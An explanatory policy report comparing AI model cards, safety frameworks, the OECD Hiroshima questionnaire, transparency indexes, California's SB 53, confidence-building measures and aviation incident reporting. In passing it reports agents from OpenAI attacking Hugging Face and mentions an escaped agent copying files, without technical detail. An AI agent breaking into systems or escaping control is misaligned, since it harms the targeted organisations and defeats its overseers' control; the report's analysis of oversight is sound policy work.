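A model card describes a single model, including its intended uses and known limits. A system card also covers the safeguards and tools around the model. A safety framework sets out what a company will do if its models become dangerous, such as withholding a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A periodic risk report gives the company's own judgement of how dangerous its models are at the time. The Anthropic report whose wording METR criticised is one example. Questionnaires collect answers to the same questions from many companies.

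| Document | Main readers | Decisions it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | Companies that build on the model, researchers | Whether to use the model for a particular job, and what to test next |
| Safety framework | Regulators, investors, the company's staff | Whether the company is keeping its promises |
| Periodic risk report | Regulators, evaluators | Whether current precautions are enough |
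| Answers to a questionnaire | Business customers, policymakers, other developers | Which supplier to choose, and which practices are common enough to require |

The pharmacy with the chatbot would mostly need the system card, because a promise about biological weapons won't help it find out whether the model gives correct doses for children.

Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have adopted model and system cards unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. If a card omits a kind of misuse, the reader can't tell whether the developer tested for it and found nothing or never thought of it.

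Safety frameworks are often too vague to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones, and that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable. If a company promises to act once a model gives attackers "substantial" help, nobody can prove that it broke the promise until somebody defines "substantial". The institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge, but its point about thresholds does not depend on its neutrality.

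### Different details for different readers

Anyone can read a system card, so developers leave out whatever might help a competitor or an attacker. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed addressing this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. They intended the scheme to make governments, developers and experts more aware of the risks, give developers reasons to adopt better safety practices, and give policymakers enough information to regulate well.

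| What developers would report | Examples | Governments | Other participating developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and use | Current and planned training runs, training methods, how people use the models | Yes | No |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Precautions | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, occasions when procedures failed | Yes | Yes |

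Competitors could copy a training plan, so only governments would see it. But if one developer finds a new way past its model's safeguards, the others need to know, because their models may have the same weakness. Governments need both kinds of information to deal with today's models and prepare for future ones. A government body would have to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them and stay impartial. Kolt and colleagues suggest specialised agencies could receive the material on cyberattacks and biological risks.

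Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join. But a developer that refused would miss the warnings, leaving its users at risk.

Commercial information and safety information overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, is a safety precaution that also improves the product. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but do not offer a precise definition, so a developer could keep an embarrassing finding from its competitors by classifying it as commercial. Two of the paper's ten contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which has its own commercial secrets to protect.

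The public does not receive these reports. The pharmacy would see nothing from them unless a government or another recipient shared it, so public documents would still have to be good enough for a customer choosing a model.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how organisations apply the code. The first version had 39 open questions in seven parts, covering risk assessment, security, transparency, internal governance and incidents, the labelling of AI-made content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. OECD (2025) listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the respondents.

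*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports and a survey of 110 people, mostly researchers and others interested in AI governance. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of specific models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems. A customer comparing two reports might therefore be comparing one company's general policy with another's handling of a single model.

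Part of the problem was that many questions asked only whether an organisation did something, so a company could confirm that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data. Most respondents didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and referred readers to their own published documents. If a company later edits a page it linked to, nobody can tell what it originally answered.

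The OECD released a second version in May 2026, which covers AI agents and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (OECD, 2026). Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, so some practices can be counted. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or use AI agents, and 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system around an agent, including the tools, data and other systems it can reach.

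The count of eight is useful because the break-in at Hugging Face depended on both the underlying model and what the agents could access. But the respondents include Paris's public transport operator and a Korean preparatory school, so the totals are poor evidence about frontier developers. An organisation may also follow a practice it didn't mention.

The OECD does not review or verify the answers. OpenAI's report is for the third quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. A customer cannot tell from a company's list of precautions whether those precautions work.

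Participation is also incomplete. The OECD's list of respondents up to 19 November doesn't include Meta or xAI. It also doesn't yet list reports from Amazon or Mistral, which pledged in May to use the new version. A voluntary questionnaire is a good way to find out what willing companies do, and it may help smaller ones learn from them, but the companies that worry regulators most can decline to answer.

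### Scoring companies on what they disclose

An index can include companies that don't volunteer to take part. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover its use and effects, including whether the developer discloses misuse incidents and has published a whistleblower protection policy.

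The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they had to gather public information themselves. An AI agent helped with the search, and the researchers checked everything it found. They then discussed the information with the companies.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
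| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

The 17-point fall in the average score since 2024 overstates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added four companies that scored badly: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

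Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points, including Mistral (37), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14). Stricter indicators could easily explain Anthropic's loss of 5 points, but probably not all of Mistral's. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

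No transparency index can show whether a company behaves well. One indicator is whether a developer discloses its risk thresholds, and a developer can earn that point even if its thresholds are far too high. A company could publish the results of every failed safety test, release the model anyway and still score well. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that IBM is open about its models, but not that they are safer than Anthropic's.

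A careful company may also publish little. Still, disclosure makes bad conduct easier to discover. If a company admits that its model failed a test, a journalist or regulator can ask why it released the model.

The index does allow some direct comparisons. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, as well as some that OpenAI did not. Those two points were for disclosing rewards for people who find flaws and how long the company keeps users' data. This comparison is useful to someone deciding which company to press for more information, but it would not help the pharmacy choose between their chatbots.

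### Why two test results may not be comparable

To choose between chatbots, the pharmacy would have to compare test results. Wan and colleagues found that developers publish many results but often leave out the details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorised answers.

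Suppose two developers publish the results below in their system cards. The figures are invented. The first result concerns a present harm and the second a frontier risk.

| Result | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies to 1,000 questions about children's medicines | 2% | 1% |
| Hacking tasks that an agent completed, out of 40 | 10% | 30% |

The figures do not show that Developer B's model is twice as safe for the pharmacy or three times as good at hacking, although they appear to.

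A's model refused to answer 5% of the medical questions, and B's refused 60%. A's model gave 20 dangerous replies among 950 answers, or 2.1%, and B's gave 10 among 400, or 2.5%. When B's model answers a parent, its answer is slightly more likely to be dangerous than one from A's. The pharmacy might still prefer B's model, but it should know about the refusals before it chooses.

On the hacking tasks, Developer A gave its agent one attempt at each. Developer B allowed ten and counted a task as completed if any attempt succeeded. If A's agent had a 10% chance on every attempt at every task, and the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten would be:

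1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

But A's agent might complete four of the tasks every time and the other 36 never. Ten attempts would then leave its score at 10%. A's model could therefore be expected to score anywhere from 10% to 65% under B's rules. B's 30% lies inside that range, so a reader can't tell which model is better at hacking.

A common format could fix both problems by requiring each developer to report the number of refusals and attempts. It should also require the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the tools and time the agent had, who judged the results, and any known overlap between the test questions and the training data. Developers could still run different tests, but readers could at least see when two tests differed.

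The two results would differ in how much of the test developers could safely publish. They could release a sample of the medical questions, and doctors could judge whether the questions were realistic. A detailed hacking task might help a criminal, so the public card could give the score and the conditions, while a trusted evaluator received the task itself. Kolt and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for governments and independent experts.

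Some developers may not want a common format. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist easier comparison if it would expose their weaknesses. Even with a common format, a developer could run a test five times and publish only the best result, so someone needs to be able to see the other four.

### California's "trust but verify" approach

California's SB 53 is an attempt to give the state some of that power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked for rules based more closely on evidence. A working group then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 came next. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it omits many of the earlier bill's most disputed provisions, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

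Under SB 53, large frontier developers must write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The state trusts them to design the precautions because they have most of the technical knowledge. They must also publish evidence about their models' risks and how they manage those risks. Government bodies can then check the claims, because developers have good reasons to overstate how safe their models are.

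This approach is stronger than a purely voluntary promise because a company that ignores its own framework can break the law. But it may also reward vagueness, since a developer takes much more legal risk by promising to stop training at a precise threshold than by promising to "consider appropriate measures". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law sets no minimum standard of safety. The advocacy group preferred the version of New York's bill at the time, which would have required reasonable precautions and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York has since moved its law closer to California's.

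The group also thought SB 53 would be hard to keep up to date. An earlier version would have let the attorney general write rules, but under the final law the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature. If developers find a way to satisfy the law without publishing anything useful, the state may need a new law to stop them.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* reviewed California's approach after its first year and identified three main gaps. The state needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, since it can't verify much without them. The government also needs enough information about serious incidents, but SB 53 didn't even cover the attack on Hugging Face. Finally, the state has to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, because capabilities might then grow so fast that a safety report would be out of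 date soon after the developer published it.

The review also leaves California to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, which may matter more for comparing them than anything else the state decides. Officials could ask for measurable thresholds and named tests, so that outsiders could check a company's promises against its conduct and compare them with another company's. If officials accept general promises instead, each company will keep using its own terms.

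Scott Singer, the review's lead writer, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, another contributor, had already presented the law as a model for others in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), written when it passed. The review discloses that three contributors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen is now at California's emergency office, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. These ties call for some caution about the review's support for letting companies design their own precautions, but they make its criticisms of the law more convincing.

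Europe's experience suggests that even a legal duty to publish may not give outsiders much to check. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. When enforcement began, researchers had assessed 39 summaries and found that 20 others were still missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. They had expected to find the summaries through simple searches, but came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Regulators could cheaply make the summaries easy to find by having every developer file its summary in one public register.

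## What can voluntary confidence-building measures by developers achieve?

Voluntary measures can help rival developers share warnings and let companies try out a practice before a law requires it. They can also help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones, but only if the measures are hard for a careless company to fake. They do little about a company that refuses to take part.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lets others see or check what an actor is doing, to reduce mistrust and the risk of escalation. Diplomats developed the idea for armies during the Cold War, and it only partly fits AI companies.

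### Hotlines, notice and observers

In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their leaders. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas describes the hotline as limited but practical. It began as a telegraph line, and the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Neither side gave up any weapons to install it, but a leader who saw the other side's ships moving could ask why before assuming hostile intent.

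The 35 countries that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 agreed to tell each other about major military activities, exchange information and invite observers, all voluntarily. A large exercise near a border looks much like the start of an invasion. Advance notice and foreign observers make it easier to believe that it is only an exercise, because a general planning a surprise attack would not want either.

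Later agreements were stricter. In Stockholm in 1986, the countries added ways to verify what they told each other, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information. Puscas acknowledges that such measures have not always worked. Even the successful ones did not settle the dispute over Europe's future, and only made it harder to start a war over it by mistake.

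### What changes when companies make the promises

Most people who read a developer's safety pledge have nothing comparable to the spies and satellites that the superpowers used to check each other's statements. The pharmacy from the earlier examples, for instance, can't send an observer to watch a model's training.

A developer that wrongly believes a rival is skimping on safety testing may shorten its own tests to keep up. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If companies could see that their rivals were testing carefully, some of that pressure might ease.

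A company profits when the public trusts it, whether or not it deserves the trust. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the basic idea was to give Americans and the companies' customers confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). That is a good aim if the technology does work as intended, but if it doesn't, a parent who trusts a chatbot's advice about medicine would be safer trusting it less.

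In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues tried to solve this problem by encouraging developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to verify. A verifiable claim would be "An outside team attacked the model for ten days, and we fixed eight of the nine serious flaws it found", because somebody could ask the team.

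"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) proposed ten ways to help developers make claims that others can check. They include institutional measures, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and incident sharing, and technical ones, such as audit trails and more accurate measurement of the computing power a project uses. The report also recommended that governments pay for computing power for academics, who could then check companies' results. The approach depends heavily on resources, because a claim can be verifiable in principle and still go unchecked if nobody can afford to run the test.

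### When should a measure change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why checking matters so much. All the figures here are invented. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful. The developer then adopts a voluntary measure, such as publishing a safety framework. Careful developers adopt it 90% of the time, but careless ones also adopt it 80% of the time, because it costs little and looks good. The chance that the developer is careful is now:

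(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The official has learned almost nothing. Now suppose inspectors check whether developers follow their frameworks and publish the results. Careless developers expect to fail, so only 20% of them adopt the measure:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

The table adds what the official should believe about a developer that declines.

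| | Careful developers that adopt | Careless developers that adopt | Belief that an adopter is careful | Belief that a refuser is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without checks | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| With checks | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

Careful developers behave the same way in both rows. The official learns more in the second because the careless ones behave differently.

A developer could try to make up for weak measures by adopting many of them, but it would need 13 unchecked measures to raise the official's belief as much as the single checked one does, even if each were independent evidence. A company that adopts one measure for publicity will probably adopt the next for the same reason, so the thirteenth would add very little.

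Like checks, large sacrifices can help distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A careless company may readily sign a statement, but it is less likely to give up a month's lead over its competitors.

The White House accord does poorly by this standard so far. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. Outsiders therefore learned little from the signing about which of the six was more careful, although they might learn more from an auditor's critical report.

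Bayes' rule covers only how a measure should change what others believe, but a measure can also make users safer. If every developer shares its warnings about a new trick for getting past safeguards, all their users are safer, even though the sharing doesn't help anyone tell which developers are careful.

### Six measures from a 2023 workshop

In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on applying the Cold War idea of confidence-building measures to AI. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), describe six kinds of measure. The participants mainly wanted to prevent human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons and wars started by misunderstanding. They left cyber risks to other forums, so they did not plan for an event like the attack on Hugging Face, some of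 whose staff contributed to the proceedings.

The first measure is the crisis hotline, which would let one government ask another whether a person or an AI system was behind an alarming action. Shoker and colleagues cite the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's identification system first mistook the airliner for a military aircraft, then corrected itself, but the crew continued to treat it as military. Faster and less transparent systems could make such mistakes more common and harder for the other side to interpret.

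A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Even so, in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, but the sentences that create the channel don't define an incident, so the governments might disagree about whether an escaped agent that copies files from a foreign company qualifies.

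Puscas describes a modest precedent from 2013, when members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed to exchange lists of the terms they used in cybersecurity, with the longer-term goal of a common glossary.

Incident sharing, the second measure, would let developers and governments learn from each other's failures. The workshop participants could not settle what should count as an incident, why anyone would join, or how to make reports accurate without exposing trade secrets and users' data. They suggested borrowing methods from other industries, such as removing names or sending reports through a trusted third party.

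Developers have since built a version for themselves. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed its information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is one of the more substantial results since the workshop, because each company has to trust its competitors not to exploit what it tells them. But outsiders can't see how often members share information, and members can warn each other without warning the people at risk.

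The third measure is publishing model and system cards, which the leading developers now do routinely. Shoker and colleagues had expected outsiders to struggle to verify the cards, and added that rival states might exaggerate or understate what their models could do.

The fourth measure is to use provenance methods and watermarks to help identify fakes. Provenance methods attach a record of origin and edits to a picture or video, and cryptography protects the record so that people can detect tampering. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Both could help a government work out whether a video of an enemy general is real, but watermarks are fragile. Rewording a text can remove its watermark, and ordinary image compression can remove some watermarks from pictures. An attacker can also add a watermark to a genuine video to make it look fake.

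A missing watermark proves little, because people who want to deceive can choose software that doesn't add one. Shoker and colleagues also expected some states to prefer untraceable content. The practice of marking AI-made content has spread anyway. China has required labels on it since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to mark it in a machine-detectable form.

The fifth measure is joint red teaming and table-top exercises. In a table-top exercise, the people who would handle a real crisis talk through an invented one, and often discover that two of them each expected the other to make the first call. Rivals can also learn how the other side makes decisions. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people tested eight companies' models at the DEF CON hackers' conference. In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held a table-top exercise on AI security incidents with government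 and industry. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models a year later. Such exercises are hardest to organise between the rivals that distrust each other most, though those rivals would probably gain the most from them.

Finally, developers can share datasets and evaluations, such as collections of requests that a model should refuse. A small company could then test its model without hiring its own specialists in biological weapons. But a good list of dangerous questions is useful to a terrorist, and US export rules restrict sharing some technical information with foreigners. Shoker and colleagues therefore suggested starting with public information that is hard to find. Refusal tests also cover only known dangers, so they would miss a weapon that a future model helped to invent. The shared software and benchmarks described earlier have put part of this proposal into practice.

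### How well have companies kept their promises?

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report vulnerabilities and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero.

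As with the transparency index, a zero reflects only what a company has made public, and companies have some reason not to describe their defences in detail. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a way that others can verify.

The next round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to identify intolerable risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks below their thresholds. Other companies joined later, and METR eventually counted 12 that had published a framework.

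The Seoul commitments gave critics a standard to hold companies to. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until weeks later. That August, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The companies had left room for such disputes by promising transparency without setting a deadline for each model. The parliamentarians could embarrass Google, but they had no power to penalise it.

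### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic made a more expensive gesture in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pretraining will begin in January instead of November. The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

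Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company will extend the delay to its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

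Amodei argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks one company's example can influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible in a small labour market where companies compete for the same researchers. However, Amodei is not a neutral witness, and a recruit's preference is less likely to persuade a rival to give up six weeks.

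Anthropic's delay of one training run will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay, so better methods can make up much of the lost time.

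Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the practice continued throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. The ranges around all these medians are wide. The group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, including a pause, so it has a reason to find his steps too small.

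Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This can be true even if Lifland's estimate is right, since a delay may erase much of a company's lead but change when the world has to deal with dangerous AI by at most a few days. The delay is a stronger signal than the White House accord because a careless company would be less likely to accept that loss.

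But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original schedule and the reasons for the change. A company might also postpone training because its chips arrived late. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could ask to see the old schedule and the list of security work that had to be finished first. If they confirmed in January that the work was done, the public would have better evidence than the length of the delay.

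### Withdrawal, self-policing and antitrust

A company can abandon a voluntary measure when it becomes expensive, which may be when it matters most. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Disclosing this in advance was better than leaving it unstated, but if several developers had similar clauses, one such release could lead them all to weaken their precautions.

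Governments can withdraw rules too. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, which made part of that summer's voluntary commitments compulsory. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the AGORA database of AI policies lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). But while the order was in force, no company could exempt itself.

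Many critics worry that pledges make laws seem unnecessary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House accord as an invitation to companies to police themselves. However, Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for federal legislation later.

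Governments have the same argument about autonomous weapons. Puscas found that countries with very different aims all support confidence-building measures, but for different reasons. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insist that such measures must not replace binding law. Türkiye wants to give them priority and proceed step by step, while Britain has argued that a treaty alone could not do what these measures do. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore support voluntary measures sincerely, to reduce risk, or use them to put off negotiations, and its statements may be the same in both cases.

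The record on AI is mixed but somewhat reassuring. The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues. In California, voluntary practice made legislation easier because companies could hardly argue that safety frameworks were impossible when they already had them. Lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made these frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. They then made the practice compulsory for large frontier developers.

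The law also lets companies choose their own thresholds, which was already a weakness of the voluntary version. Whoever designs a voluntary practice may end up designing much of the later legal duty. This gives governments and critics a reason to take part early, before one company's practices become the minimum standard for every company.

However, they are often absent. Six technology executives signed the White House accord, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement binds its members. The mother of the sick child is not a party to either. Puscas stresses that a confidence-building measure can create trust only if its parties develop its procedures together. By that standard, a pledge that companies write without consulting the public is a weak way to gain the public's confidence, even if the companies keep it fully.

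Cooperation between competitors can also break antitrust law, which in the United States prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a security warning is fairly safe, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement between developers to delay their next models would be much riskier, because it could look like a cartel restricting supply. Anthropic avoided this problem by acting alone, but the employees warned in their statement that competition discourages companies from doing so. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. If a law set the pace, companies would not need to agree on it among themselves.

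### Which measures help with present harms?

The 2023 workshop focused on international security, but Shoker and colleagues note that some of its measures were already in development as consumer protections. Most of the measures could help people whom AI is harming now, though several would need to be redesigned.

| Measure | Possible use for present harms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Very little | Governments set them up for emergencies between states |
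| Incident sharing | Warning other developers that a chatbot encourages self-harm | The Forum's agreement focuses on public safety and national security |
| Model and system cards | Telling the pharmacy whether anyone tested advice about children's medicines | Developers decide what to include |
| Provenance and watermarks | Helping a bank or a family recognise a faked video | Criminals can use tools that add no mark |
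| Red teaming and table-top exercises | Rehearsing what a hospital does when its software records the wrong dose | Organisers choose the scenarios |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Letting small developers test medical advice in many languages | Test questions can leak into training data |

Shared datasets of test questions look especially promising. Questions about children's medicines are much less dangerous to circulate than questions about viruses, so developers could exchange them with competitors, hospitals and foreign companies without the worst security problems. Sharing would also benefit people who use cheaper models from small companies, because those companies rarely have a team of doctors to write their tests.

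Provenance can help a news agency prove that its own photograph is genuine, but it would not have protected the 81-year-old man in Taiwan whose bank stopped a romance scam. It could have helped him only if he had known that the pictures might carry a mark and the fraudster had used software that added one. The bank staff protected him better by questioning the payment.

Table-top exercises could change most easily, because they need no new technology. A developer that rehearses with government officials for an agent's escape could also rehearse the pharmacy case with a hospital, a patients' group and the company that built the app. The participants would have to decide who switches off the chatbot's dosing answers, who warns the parents who have already received one, and who pays for a helpline for them.

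## Who should run shared institutions, and who should see the reports?

The organisation that collects confidential reports should be separate from the one that punishes people, and neither should investigate a disaster it may have helped to cause. American aviation works roughly this way. Victims, officials and other developers need to see reports quickly. The public can wait a little longer but should eventually learn which company was involved.

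### How American aviation divides the work

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for telling TWA's pilots, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

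The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon decided that people would be more open with an organisation that couldn't punish them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved. It also cuts off the strip of the form with the reporter's name, stamps it and sends it back as a receipt without keeping a copy. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

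Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days avoids a fine or a suspended licence. The violation must have been inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence, and the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years. If the FAA learns of the violation from somebody else, it can still open a case and find that the pilot broke the rule, but it waives the penalty.

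A separate organisation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out in 1974 because the department's rules and operations could contribute to a crash. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* notes that the board can recommend changes but cannot require them. The FAA remains responsible for enforcement.

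NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. It says the reports also helped bring about the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents this prevented. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* states that recipients carried out 82% of the roughly 12,700 recommendations it had closed by August 2024. That excludes nearly 3,000 still open. These figures show that people use the system and often act on its advice, but flying also became safer for many other reasons.

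The system can still fail badly. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), pilots had reported about 18 close calls a year between helicopters and airplanes there through one of several reporting programmes. Tracking data showed that airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically an average of 390 times a month. Most of those encounters may have been harmless, but on two helicopter routes the aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other more than five times a month.

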